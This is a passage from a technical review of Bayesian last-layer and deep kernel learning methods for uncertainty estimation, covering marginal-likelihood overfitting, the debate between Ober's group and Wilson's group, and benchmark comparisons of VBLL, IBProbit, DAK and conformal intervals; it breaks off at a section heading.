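Most kernels have an adjustable overall scale, the signal variance η. Let K = ηC, where C contains the correlations between training points, and let σ² = rη and A = C + rI. Apart from a constant, the log marginal likelihood is then

−(N/2) log η − ½ log det A − yᵀA⁻¹y/(2η).

The last term measures how well the model fits the data. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives η = yᵀA⁻¹y/N, and substituting this value makes the term −N/2 for any kernel and any targets.

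Ober and colleagues conclude that any difference between trained kernels must come from the other two terms. They see little room to reduce η without harming the fit, so they expect training to mainly reduce det A. This determinant is small when the training points are highly correlated. A kernel with enough adjustable parameters could therefore raise its marginal likelihood by correlating all the points, including those that are barely related.

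A small experiment with 200 data points and one input matched this account. In five training runs, the data-fit term settled near −100, which is −N/2. An ordinary RBF kernel gave a smooth curve, while the deep kernel gave correlations close to 1 across the whole input range and a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly. A plain network with the same layers and number of training steps overfitted less than the deep kernel.

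### Results on real data

Ober and colleagues then compared deep kernel learning with ordinary networks of the same depth on five regression datasets. They trained each model twice, once using the full dataset at every step and once using mini-batches. The table shows the test NLL on rescaled targets. Values can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

| Dataset | GP on raw inputs | Network, full batch | Network, mini-batches | DKL, full batch | DKL, mini-batches |
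|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.33 | 132.41 | 5.61 | 67.55 | 1.12 |
| Energy | −0.15 | 0.04 | −0.62 | 2.63 | −1.22 |
| Kin40K | −0.33 | −1.17 | −1.51 | −1.33 | −1.73 |
| Power | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| Protein | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.86 | 1.29 |

With full batches, deep kernel learning did worse than the ordinary network on three datasets and better on Boston and Kin40K. The two better results are less reassuring than they look. On Boston, both models overfitted severely, and the network's noise variance came from its tiny training errors.

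Mini-batches improved deep kernel learning on all five datasets, even though the marginal likelihood, or the bound on it, was lower on four of them. On Energy, the log marginal likelihood per example was 3.01 with full batches, while the bound was 1.21 with mini-batches. On the fifth dataset, Kin40K, the full-batch model may not have finished training, because limited computing time capped full-batch runs at 8,000 steps. A higher marginal likelihood was therefore a poor guide to which training method would predict better.

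The image experiments started from a trained 18-layer network. One version froze the network and fitted only a Gaussian process on its features, while another then trained the network and the Gaussian process jointly on the ELBO. The comparison model was the same network with further ordinary training. The UTKFace task is to predict age from a set of about 24,000 face photographs. The table shows how the test NLL changed when the batch size rose from 100 to 200 on UTKFace and from 100 to 500 on CIFAR-10. Augmentation means randomly cropping and flipping the training images.

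| Task | Ordinary network | GP on frozen features | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 53.72 → 48.48 | 7.55 → 5.36 | 4.74 → 10.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 → 2.88 | 1.14 → 1.07 | 1.13 → 1.45 |
| UTKFace, augmented | 1.22 → 2.72 | 0.92 → 0.63 | 0.76 → 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.90 → 1.38 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.84 |

With small batches, joint training did slightly better than freezing the features. With larger batches it did worse in every case, even though its ELBO was higher. Ober and colleagues attribute the success of deep kernel learning to the regularising effect of noise in mini-batch training.

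Two details weaken this explanation. First, the number of training steps stayed the same, so the larger batches also meant two to five times as many passes over the data, which could increase overfitting by itself. Second, Ober and colleagues suggest that mini-batch noise helps deep kernel learning more than it helps ordinary networks, but in three of the four rows, the larger batch raised the ordinary network's NLL more than the jointly trained model's.

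### The reply from the inventors of deep kernel learning

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object to the step from the constant data-fit term to high correlation. The best value of η depends on the other kernel parameters and on the targets. After substituting it, training has to minimise

(N/2) log( yᵀA⁻¹y/N ) + ½ log det A,

and the first of these terms still measures fit. They add that if the original argument were right, it would apply to ordinary kernels too. An RBF kernel can make all its correlations approach 1 by choosing an enormous length-scale, and Gaussian process fits would then look almost like straight lines.

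The three-point example, with targets −1, 0 and 1, shows what prevents this. The table uses an RBF kernel and a noise variance one quarter of the signal variance, and lower sums are better.

| Length-scale | Correlation between z = −1 and z = 1 | (N/2) log η | ½ log det A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | −0.77 | 0.05 | −0.72 |
| Very long | 1.00 | 1.47 | −0.80 | 0.67 |

The long length-scale improves the determinant term by 0.85. But the points at z = −1 and z = 1 have opposite targets, so treating them as almost identical requires a much larger signal variance, which adds a penalty of 2.24.

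The reply therefore shows that the derivation does not establish a general mechanism. The data-fit term equals −N/2 at the optimum, but this does not imply that training will correlate all the points. The same objection applies to van Amersfoort and colleagues' explanation of feature collapse, which also relies on the data-fit term being nearly constant.

The reply does not refute the overfitting that Ober and colleagues observed, and it reports no new experiments. Ober and colleagues had also limited their argument to kernels flexible enough to raise the correlations without losing much fit, which excludes an RBF kernel with one length-scale. Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can favour models that generalise poorly, but they disagree with Ober and colleagues about how much this matters in practice. They cite other work in which deep kernel learning performed well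 with full batches.

### Why a good fit does not protect against memorising

A flexible network can score well on both terms at once by memorising the targets. Suppose we set the target for each of 100 training inputs to +1 or −1 by tossing a fair coin, so the inputs contain no information about the targets. The best model ignores the inputs and predicts 0 with a noise variance of 1, which gives a log marginal likelihood of −141.9.

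Suppose the backbone has learned a single feature that equals the target at every training input. With a standard Gaussian prior on the last-layer weight and a noise variance of 0.01, the log marginal likelihood is +133.3. The determinant penalty, ½ log det(S⁻¹), is only 4.6. If the feature is +1 or −1 at new inputs, it will match the coin half the time. The model's average test NLL will then be about 98, compared with 1.42 for the model that ignores the inputs.

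In this model, every pair of training points has a correlation of +1 or −1, so the determinant of the kernel matrix is small, as Ober and colleagues' argument requires. The fit is also nearly perfect, so the data-fit term identified in the reply does not prevent these correlations.

The same calculation applies to any Bayesian last layer with fewer weights (d) than training points (N). As σ² shrinks, the determinant penalty grows no faster than (d/2) log(1/σ²), while the gain from an exact fit grows as (N/2) log(1/σ²), so the marginal likelihood has no upper limit if the backbone can reproduce the targets. The penalty accounts for uncertainty about the last-layer weights, but not for the freedom to choose the backbone's weights, which may number in the millions.

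### Last-layer models have the same problem

In *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020) note that estimates of the noise variance tend towards zero when the backbone's weights are not penalised. Weight decay prevents this, but with it, training tends to leave out features that vary only in a gap between training points, because they require larger weights and have no effect on the likelihood. Without such features, the last layer cannot express uncertainty in the gap. In one-dimensional tests, Thakur and colleagues found that models trained on the marginal likelihood were often almost as certain inside a gap as beside the data.

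Thakur and colleagues also claim to prove that, without weight decay, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as the features grow. This result is wrong because their formula reverses the sign of the determinant term. In the three-point example, multiplying both features by ten lowers the log marginal likelihood from −3.50 to −7.57.

LUNA trains several linear outputs on the same features. The loss rewards each output for fitting the data and penalises pairs of outputs whose gradients with respect to the input point in similar directions. The outputs therefore agree at the training points but extrapolate differently. After training, LUNA discards these outputs and applies ordinary Bayesian linear regression to the features.

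Thakur and colleagues tested this on six regression tasks after removing the middle of the range of one input. A conventionally trained last-layer model had lower epistemic uncertainty inside the gap than outside it on four tasks. LUNA had higher uncertainty inside the gap on five, by 29% to 416%, although the results varied widely between runs. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel had higher uncertainty inside the gap on four.

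Watson, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Derivative Bayesian Last Layer Networks*, test the exact marginal likelihood more directly. They argue that training makes the features cluster around the shape of the mean prediction, leaving too few alternatives to it between the data points. To counter this, they place a prior on the slope of the function. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the inputs, the slope at x is Jᵀw, and its posterior is Gaussian with mean Jᵀw̄ and covariance JᵀSJ. The training objective is the log marginal likelihood minus the KL divergence from a broad Gaussian prior on the slope to this posterior.

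This divergence becomes large when the model's uncertainty about the slope is too small, so training favours features that leave the slope uncertain. Because the data do not include slopes, the penalty can increase uncertainty between training points with little effect on the fit. The method evaluates the divergence at random locations near the training inputs, so training now requires sampling, but prediction still has a closed form.

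The next table gives the test NLL on four datasets with gaps in the training data. The networks used leaky ReLU, a common nonlinearity.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Last layer, exact marginal likelihood | With the slope prior | GP, RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5,800.9 | 115.9 | 11.7 | 4.0 |
| CO2 | 15.7 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Sarcos | 199.5 | 379.7 | 52.0 | 5.1 |
| WAM | 39.5 | 378.9 | 35.4 | 2.1 |

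On Sarcos and WAM, the last-layer model trained on the exact marginal likelihood did worse than a network with no Bayesian layer, and the same happened with tanh networks. The slope prior helped on all four datasets, but the model remained far more overconfident than a Gaussian process on three of them. The slope prior made much less difference on four standard datasets without gaps. For example, it lowered the NLL from 2.90 to 2.60 on Boston and left it at 2.77 on Power.

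### Which remedies address the cause?

The most direct remedy is to put a distribution over the backbone's weights as well. Ober and colleagues did this in the 200-point example by sampling all the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which removed the jagged fit. For images, they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to ordinary training steps so that the weights visited approximate draws from the posterior. On UTKFace without augmentation, sampling lowered the NLL from 4.74 to −0.42 for the deep kernel model and from 48.73 to −0.39 for an ordinary network. Nearly all of this improvement came from averaging over the backbone's weights, since the Gaussian process layer lowered the NLL by only another 0.03.

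Ober (2022) concludes in a later thesis, *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, that it is better to be as "fully Bayesian" as possible. Ober and Rasmussen (2019) had viewed last-layer inference more favourably. The drawback of the fully Bayesian approach is that prediction no longer takes a single pass through the network.

Training the backbone in the ordinary way and then freezing it keeps the single pass. The marginal likelihood selects only a few settings, which is the task it is reliable for. In Ober and colleagues' image tests, this was the only version that did not get worse with larger batches. But freezing can't undo overfitting from the original training. Thakur and colleagues found that ordinary training also produces features with too little variation in the gaps.

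Wilson and colleagues suggest a conditional marginal likelihood, which scores the model's predictions for part of the data after it has learned from the rest. In the three-point example, −1.55 of the total −3.50 comes from predicting the first target from the prior alone. Dropping that term avoids penalising a model for a poor prior that a little data would correct. They cite experiments by Lotfi and others in which this objective improved deep kernel learning, especially on small datasets, and they recommend it mainly to reduce underfitting. The model can still memorise the targets, because the backbone trains on the same targets that the objective scores. In the coin example, a memorised feature would predict the second half of the targets almost perfectly after the last layer had learned from the first half.

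### Does mini-batch noise protect VBLL?

The VBLL bound alone does not prevent overfitting. Its maximum for any given features equals the exact log marginal likelihood, so both objectives rank features the same way.

The fixed prior on σ² helps a little. With Harrison and colleagues' regression settings, the best σ² for the memorised feature in the coin example is close to 1/(N + 2), or 0.0098 for 100 points, instead of zero. The objective now has a maximum, but it is still about 230 higher for the memorised feature than for the model that ignores the inputs. The fixed prior on the last-layer weights has little effect because the memorised feature needs a weight of only 1. The only other explicit protection is weight decay on the backbone.

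Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that one might expect joint training to make the posterior too narrow when the prior on the backbone is weak, but they report that the noise from mini-batch training prevents this in practice. This explanation is plausible because their objective, unlike the exact marginal likelihood, allows mini-batches.

Harrison and colleagues' regression benchmarks do not isolate the effect of this noise. They compared VBLL with Watson and colleagues' results from training on the exact marginal likelihood. VBLL's NLL was better on three of six datasets, the same on one, and worse on two, including Energy, where it was 1.37 compared with 0.69 for the exact method. Besides using different batch sizes, the two methods treated the prior differently: VBLL kept its prior settings fixed, while the exact method adjusted them during training. Harrison and colleagues list this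 difference as a possible reason for VBLL's better results, along with the greater robustness of variational inference when a model's assumptions are wrong.

The batch-size experiments of Ober and colleagues are more direct, but they used an RBF kernel with inducing points instead of a linear last layer, and they changed the number of passes over the data along with the batch size. A cleaner test would train VBLL at several batch sizes with the same number of passes, then measure its NLL on ordinary test data and inside gaps. If mini-batch noise protects the model from overfitting, its calibration depends on the batch size, which people usually choose for speed or to fit the available memory.

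## How well calibrated are these models in benchmark tests?

Calibration varies a lot between datasets and backbones, and many published comparisons were unfair to some methods. The most careful comparison, from October 2026, used the same backbones and nearly the same amount of tuning for every method. The original 2024 VBLL tests are now mainly of historical interest, but they cover a wider range of methods.

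### The first VBLL image tests

Harrison and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer image network with unusually wide layers. In the table, "frozen" means that they fitted the last layer to an already trained network. The ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL |
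|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.028 | 0.183 | 0.107 | 0.941 |
| SNGP | 0.017 | 0.149 | 0.030 | 0.761 |
| Discriminative VBLL | 0.022 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.913 |
| Discriminative VBLL, frozen | 0.024 | 0.176 | 0.063 | 0.831 |
| Generative VBLL | 0.021 | 0.174 | 0.051 | 0.945 |
| Generative VBLL, frozen | 0.035 | 0.533 | 0.186 | 3.026 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.010 | 0.133 | 0.210 | 1.048 |
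| Ensemble | 0.011 | 0.124 | 0.041 | 0.674 |

Discriminative VBLL was better calibrated than the ordinary network on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but SNGP had a lower ECE and NLL than VBLL on both. Last-layer Laplace had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10 and the highest on CIFAR-100, where its ECE was about twice that of the ordinary network. Averaging over the posterior usually lowers confidence, so if the ordinary network was overconfident, Laplace probably made it underconfident. A poorly chosen prior variance could explain the result.

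On CIFAR-100, training discriminative VBLL jointly with its backbone gave a lower ECE but a higher NLL than freezing the backbone. Both versions had an accuracy of 80.7%. The jointly trained model's average confidence was closer to its accuracy, but it gave less probability to the correct classes overall.

The rows are not fully comparable. The OOD detection scores for the ordinary network and SNGP are identical to those published by Liu and colleagues, which suggests that these rows come from that earlier paper. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had an accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 96.3% for last-layer Laplace. Laplace rarely changes the predicted class, so it probably started from a better network, which may explain some of its advantage in ECE and NLL. The comparison also lacks a network with temperature scaling, which might have achieved much of the improvement with one extra constant.

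The published error bars for two CIFAR-10 ECEs also look like misprints. They are ±0.028 for the ordinary network, the same as the ECE itself, and ±0.092 for the ensemble, eight times its ECE.

In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, discriminative VBLL separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.960 for SNGP and 0.946 for the ordinary network. Generative VBLL, which used the density of the features as its score, reached only 0.925. Harrison and colleagues explain that training does not guarantee that the learned densities match the real distribution of the features. Re-estimating the covariances from the trained features raised the AUROC to 0.950 but often made the class predictions overconfident.

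### VBLL on tabular data and text

Harrison and colleagues also tested VBLL on six regression datasets with at most about 10,000 examples each, and took the baseline results from Watson and colleagues. NLL combines accuracy with calibration. To partly separate them, we can compare each NLL with 1.42 + log(RMSE), which is the NLL of a Gaussian model that predicts the same standard deviation for every input, equal to its root-mean-square error (RMSE). The table gives each NLL, with its difference from this value in parentheses. A large positive difference means the predicted variances were the wrong size, and a negative one means the model usefully varied its uncertainty between inputs. The differences are approximate because they use averages over several splits of the data.

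| Dataset | Ordinary network | VBLL | GP on raw inputs, RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.60 (+0.08) | 2.55 (+0.06) | 2.41 (−0.05) |
| Concrete | 3.04 (+0.06) | 3.22 (+0.17) | 3.08 (−0.07) |
| Energy | 1.44 (+0.66) | 1.37 (+0.09) | 0.66 (0.00) |
| Power | 2.77 (+0.01) | 2.73 (+0.01) | 2.76 (+0.03) |
| Wine | 0.96 (0.00) | 1.02 (+0.03) | 0.45 (−0.39) |
| Yacht | 5.14 (+3.78) | 1.29 (+0.02) | 0.17 (−0.33) |

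VBLL's variances were about the right size overall on every dataset except Concrete. The ordinary network's variances were badly wrong on Energy and Yacht, and VBLL corrected most of this error. On Energy, VBLL had the better NLL even though its RMSE was higher (0.87 compared with 0.53).

The Gaussian process still had a lower NLL than VBLL on five of the six datasets. On Energy and Yacht, its RMSE was about half VBLL's. On Wine and Yacht, the Gaussian process also distinguished easy inputs from hard ones, which VBLL's fixed noise variance makes difficult. With so few examples, an exact Gaussian process is practical, so it matters little here that VBLL needs less computation.

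Two other cells in these regression tables look like misprints. The tables give Watson and colleagues' slope-prior model an NLL of 4.80 on Energy, the same number as its RMSE on Concrete. They give VBLL with a Bayesian backbone an RMSE of 0.062 on Energy, less than a sixth of any other method's.

Harrison and colleagues also classified film reviews as positive or negative. They took text features from the final layer of OPT-175B, a language model from 2022, and trained two VBLL classifiers and an ordinary small network on them. They trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 25,000 reviews and always tested on the same 25,000 other reviews. When labels were scarce, both VBLL classifiers had much lower NLL and ECE than the ordinary network. A Bayesian last layer should help most in this case, because a few labels leave the weights very uncertain. However, a more strongly regularised ordinary network might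 also have been less overconfident.

### The Deep Additive Kernel tests

Zhao and colleagues compared their DAK model with three other deep kernel models on six regression datasets. One uses a Gaussian process with 64 learned inducing points, another is SV-DKL, and the third is AV-DKL, a newer version that uses a neural network to choose inducing points for each input. All the models had the same small backbone and training settings. The table gives the test NLL with 64 features, averaged over five data splits.

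| Dataset | Ordinary network | GP, inducing points | SV-DKL | AV-DKL | DAK, closed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 3.092 | 1.206 | 1.235 | 1.250 | 0.898 |
| Parkinsons | 2.724 | 4.940 | 3.193 | 2.397 | 2.801 |
| Wine | 1.231 | 1.325 | 1.460 | 1.221 | 1.153 |
| Kin40K | 0.749 | 0.763 | 0.748 | 0.745 | 0.741 |
| Protein | 1.421 | 1.278 | 1.276 | 1.278 | 1.018 |
| KEGG | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.769 | 0.759 | 0.748 |

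The closed-form DAK model did best on five datasets. The exception was Parkinsons, where results varied so much between splits that the ranking means little.

These scores are weak evidence about calibration. On Kin40K, the DAK model had an RMSE of 0.069. If the RMSE and NLL use the same scale, a constant standard deviation equal to the RMSE would give an NLL of −1.25, but the actual NLL was 0.741. All five models scored between 0.741 and 0.763, which suggests that their predicted variances were far too large. Ober and colleagues reported an NLL of −1.73 for deep kernel learning on the same dataset. The DAK model's advantage on Kin40K therefore seems to come from slightly smaller errors rather than more accurate variances.

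The image tests used an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a pretrained 34-layer network for CIFAR-100. These results are for mini-batches of 128.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary network | GP, inducing points | SV-DKL | DAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 94.7% | 77.4% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 0.252 | 1.790 | 0.312 | 0.256 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
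| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 75.9% | 1.0% | 74.5% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-100, NLL | 1.018 | 4.605 | 1.041 | 1.001 |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 0.086 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.041 |

The DAK model had a better NLL and ECE than SV-DKL on both datasets. Compared with the ordinary network, it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, but it halved the ECE on CIFAR-100. Zhao and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to the network.

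The tests were also repeated with mini-batches of 1,024. On CIFAR-10, the DAK model's ELBO per example was −0.002 with both batch sizes, but its test NLL rose from 0.256 to 0.345 with the larger batches. This fits the idea that mini-batch noise protects last-layer models from overfitting, and the number of passes through the data stayed at 200. But the larger batches also meant an eighth as many training steps, and no ordinary network was trained with them for comparison.

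### A useless model with an excellent ECE

The Gaussian process with inducing points learned nothing on CIFAR-100, yet it has the lowest ECE in Zhao and colleagues' table (0.003, bolded as the best result). Its accuracy was 1.04%, about what random guessing would achieve with 100 classes. Its NLL of 4.605 is log(100), the score of a model that gives every class a probability of 1% for every image. Such a model has an ECE near zero because its confidence is always 1% and it is correct about 1% of the time.

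The failure is obvious from the NLL and from the Brier score, which would be 0.99 for equal class probabilities and 0 for perfect predictions. Models that have learned a little can also have a low ECE, which is useful only alongside good accuracy or a good NLL. With the larger batches on CIFAR-10, the same method had the lowest ECE of the three deep kernel models, 0.027, but an accuracy of only 16.9%.

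This failure is also weak evidence about deep kernel learning in general, since DUE trained successfully on CIFAR-10 with only ten inducing points. The failed baseline used 512 and probably needed different training settings.

### Frozen features in the 2026 comparison

Marković and colleagues compared IBProbit with an ordinary linear layer using temperature scaling and with discriminative VBLL using diagonal covariances. All three methods received the same stored features from DINOv3, a recent family of image networks trained without labels. The five tasks were to identify pet breeds, dishes, flowers, car models and textures, with between 1,020 and about 75,800 training images.

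The tuning was unusually thorough. For each method and dataset, an automatic search aimed to complete 100 trials of up to 30,000 training steps each. The final results are averages over ten new runs with the best settings. VBLL was at a slight disadvantage because it had six settings to tune in its 100 trials, while each alternative had three. The linear layer's temperature was fitted separately on validation data.

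With the largest backbone, DINOv3-Huge, IBProbit had the best accuracy and NLL on all five tasks. VBLL did not have a lower NLL than the temperature-scaled linear layer on any task. The next table gives the results for two tasks.

| Task and measure | Linear layer with temperature scaling | VBLL | IBProbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models, accuracy | 88.4% | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| Car models, NLL | 0.372 | 0.388 | 0.257 |
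| Pet breeds, NLL | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.171 |

VBLL's settings may explain why it behaved so much like an ordinary linear layer. For flowers, the search set the KL term's weight to 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. If this weight multiplies the KL divergence directly, the standard value is 1/N, or 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ for 1,020 images. The chosen weight would then affect the posterior much as counting every image about 2,600 times would, leaving very little uncertainty in the last layer. The weights for the other four tasks were also small, between 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

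IBProbit's advantage depended on the size of the backbone. With DINOv3-Small, it had the lowest NLL for flowers and cars, but the temperature-scaled linear layer did better on the other three tasks. For pets, for example, the linear layer's NLL was 0.437 and IBProbit's was 0.464. IBProbit also trailed the linear layer on three tasks with the Base backbone and two with the Large one. The settings were tuned only on the Huge backbone and reused on the smaller ones, so any of the methods might do better on those with separate tuning.

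Most of IBProbit's improvement may come from higher accuracy rather than better calibration. Its higher accuracy comes from its mean weights, and higher accuracy lowers NLL even when calibration stays the same. Marković and colleagues omit ECE because it depends on the choice of bins. That objection is reasonable, but without a separate measure of calibration, it is hard to distinguish the effect of accuracy from that of calibration.

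IBProbit was also less reliable to train on the pets task. Its best settings there were close to settings that make training fail. About one in nine search trials with the same batch size and number of inner iterations diverged, but all ten final runs succeeded.

### Detecting unfamiliar images with the same features

The OOD tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and DINOv3-Huge as the backbone. Each method scored an image by the probability of its most likely class. The table gives the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, so lower is better.

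| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Linear layer with temperature scaling | VBLL | IBProbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

VBLL did better at detection than the linear layer on all three pairs, and IBProbit did better still. Detection and calibration did not always improve together. On CIFAR-100 itself, IBProbit had the highest accuracy by 0.3 percentage points but the worst NLL (0.203, compared with 0.188 for the linear layer and 0.193 for VBLL).

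IBProbit's detection results were sensitive to how the hyperparameter search ranked trials. It used each trial's lowest validation NLL averaged over two consecutive evaluations. When Marković and colleagues averaged over five instead, the search selected the smallest process noise allowed, and the false positive rate for CIFAR-10 against SVHN tripled. This suggests that the last layer's variance contributes to detection, although process noise also affects the mean weights. It also shows that validation NLL on familiar images is an unreliable way to choose settings for detecting unfamiliar ones.

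### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

Marković and colleagues then trained the whole DINOv3-Huge network on ImageNet for two passes through the data, with five runs per method. The shifted images came from four variants of ImageNet: artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), difficult photographs (ImageNet-A), a new collection of ordinary photographs (ImageNet-V2) and sketches (ImageNet-Sketch).

| Measure | Linear layer with temperature scaling | VBLL | IBProbit |
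|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images, accuracy | 88.8% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| Familiar images, NLL | 0.389 | 0.403 | 0.374 |
| Familiar images, Brier score | 0.167 | 0.169 | 0.163 |
| Shifted images, accuracy | 83.2% | 83.7% | 84.0% |
| Shifted images, NLL | 0.719 | 0.704 | 0.696 |
| Shifted images, Brier score | 0.248 | 0.242 | 0.235 |

These results give better evidence that IBProbit improves the probabilities themselves. Every run with the ordinary linear layer at some point exceeded the accuracy IBProbit reached after one pass through the data, but none matched IBProbit's NLL of 0.376 or Brier score of 0.165 at any evaluation.

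VBLL had a worse NLL than the temperature-scaled network on familiar images but a better one on shifted images. Its NLL on shifted images was also close to IBProbit's, given the variation between runs. Each VBLL prediction was an average over only 20 random draws, compared with 200 in the tests on frozen features. Sampling noise raises the expected NLL, so more draws or a closed-form approximation might have narrowed the gap on familiar images.

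IBProbit had the highest NLL on sketches, 1.33, compared with 1.29 for temperature scaling and 1.25 for VBLL. The average over the four shifted datasets does not show this. On ImageNet-V2, all three methods had a similar NLL by the end of training. On artistic renditions, the temperature-scaled network was slightly better than IBProbit at detecting that the images were unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.673 compared with 0.663. For all three methods, detection on this dataset was better partway through training and declined with further training, while accuracy and NLL stayed stable or improved.

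IBProbit learned much faster at the start. After about 33,000 images, its NLL was 0.80, compared with 1.09 for the ordinary linear layer and 1.65 for VBLL. It reached the final scores of the temperature-scaled network after 8.7 hours, half the 17.4 hours of that network's complete runs. This comparison slightly favours IBProbit, because its time is measured only until it first reached those scores, while the network's time covers the full runs. No VBLL run reached those scores in 18.1 hours.

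Marković and colleagues developed IBProbit, so the winning method in this comparison is their own. They released their code, which should make the results easier to check.

### The *probly* benchmark

*probly* (November 2026), an independent benchmark of many uncertainty methods on three tasks, gives VBLL some support. In selective prediction, a classifier can decline to answer when it is uncertain, and the score is its accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over different refusal rates. On ImageNet, an ordinary 50-layer network was already highly competitive at this. For OOD detection, ensembles and several other methods clearly outperformed the ordinary network.

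In active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next, VBLL came close to the ensembles on CIFAR-10 while training only one network. So did DUQ, a single-network method that measures the distance from an input's features to the centre of each class. Each run began with 1,000 labelled images and added 1,000 more in each of nine rounds.

VBLL's advantage may have come at least partly from better predictions, rather than from its epistemic variance choosing better images. Ensembles that selected images at random did as well as an ordinary network that selected those whose two most likely classes had the closest probabilities, so much of the ensembles' advantage came from better predictions. On two tabular datasets, no method beat an ordinary network that used this closest-probability rule, and most did not beat one that selected at random. On both kinds of data, selecting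 by total uncertainty worked at least as well as selecting by epistemic uncertainty alone.

### Guaranteed coverage with conformal intervals

For regression, conformal prediction offers a way to correct the overall size of the intervals with held-out data. It is similar in spirit to temperature scaling, but it also guarantees coverage. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CLAPS*, combine it with last-layer Laplace as follows:

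1. Train a network to predict both a mean and a noise variance h(x)² for each input.
2. Freeze the network and compute the last-layer covariance S = (I/α + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ/h(xᵢ)²)⁻¹, where α is the prior variance. Noisy training examples count for less.
3. Add the two kinds of uncertainty to get v(x) = h(x)² + φ(x)ᵀSφ(x).
4. On held-out examples, divide each absolute error by √v(x) and sort the results.
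5. For 90% intervals and n held-out examples, let q be the value at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. The interval for a new input is its predicted mean ± q√v(x).

With 99 held-out examples, q is the 90th smallest value. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the interval contains the target with at least 90% probability, even if the network and its posterior are poor. Multiplying every v(x) by 100 would make q ten times smaller and leave the intervals unchanged. Good coverage is therefore not evidence that the Bayesian last layer is calibrated. The last layer affects only the relative widths of the intervals for different inputs.

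Kim and colleagues tested this method on eight real datasets, with 20 random splits of each, against the same network and conformal step without the term φᵀSφ. Coverage was 89.8% with the term and 90.0% without it, and the term made the intervals 1.3% narrower on average. It also improved the interval score by 1.1%. This score adds the width of an interval to a penalty for any target outside it, so lower is better. The improvement in the score was 1.8% for the fifth of test inputs whose features were farthest from the training data.

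By comparison, replacing the input-dependent noise variance with a single constant width made the interval score 25.5% worse, so most of the benefit of varying the width came from predicting the noise, and little came from the last layer. In one simulation with few training examples in one region, the last-layer term improved the interval score from 2.68 to 2.64, but constant-width intervals scored 2.55. In another, a simpler version of Laplace that weighted every training example equally improved the score from 3.64 to 3.60.

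The 90% guarantee applies to the average over all inputs, so coverage can be lower in a particular group. The guarantee also fails when the data change. Kim and colleagues warn that feature collapse can make the interval too narrow for a very unusual input.

### Which tests compare the two families fairly?

A fair comparison between Bayesian last layers and deep kernel models would use the same backbone for both and tune their settings equally thoroughly. None of the benchmarks described here clearly meets both conditions.

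Among tests of last-layer classifiers, the DINOv3 tests come closest to meeting these conditions, but they include no deep kernel model or Gaussian process. Harrison and colleagues compared VBLL with SNGP, which approximates a Gaussian process, on the same type of network. However, they probably took SNGP's scores from the earlier paper, in which case they did not tune it alongside VBLL. SNGP also applies spectral normalisation to the backbone, so the difference in ECE does not isolate the effect of the output layer.

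Zhao and colleagues gave the DAK model and the other deep kernel models the same feature extractor and training settings. Because the DAK model is also a Bayesian last layer, this comes closest of these tests to comparing the two families. But the same settings don't suit every method equally well, as the failed Gaussian process on CIFAR-100 shows. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test VBLL or last-layer Laplace models. Kristiadi and colleagues did use the same backbones for last-layer Laplace and SV-DKL in their experiments on noise and OOD detection.

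The first release of *probly* includes VBLL, Laplace and SNGP, but not DUE or deep kernel learning with inducing points. Adding either of the missing methods to the DINOv3 comparison would be a more direct test, because the stored features and tuning procedure already exist.

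## Is uncertainty in the last layer enough?

A Bayesian last layer treats the features as exact, although limited data leave the backbone's weights uncertain too. Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) disagree about how much this matters. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, argue that it makes the epistemic variance too small, and they propose a correction. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson and colleagues compare uncertainty in the last layer with uncertainty in the whole network and find no practical difference. (The first author is Joseph Wilson, not the Andrew Wilson who worked on deep kernel learning.)

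### What the earlier layers add

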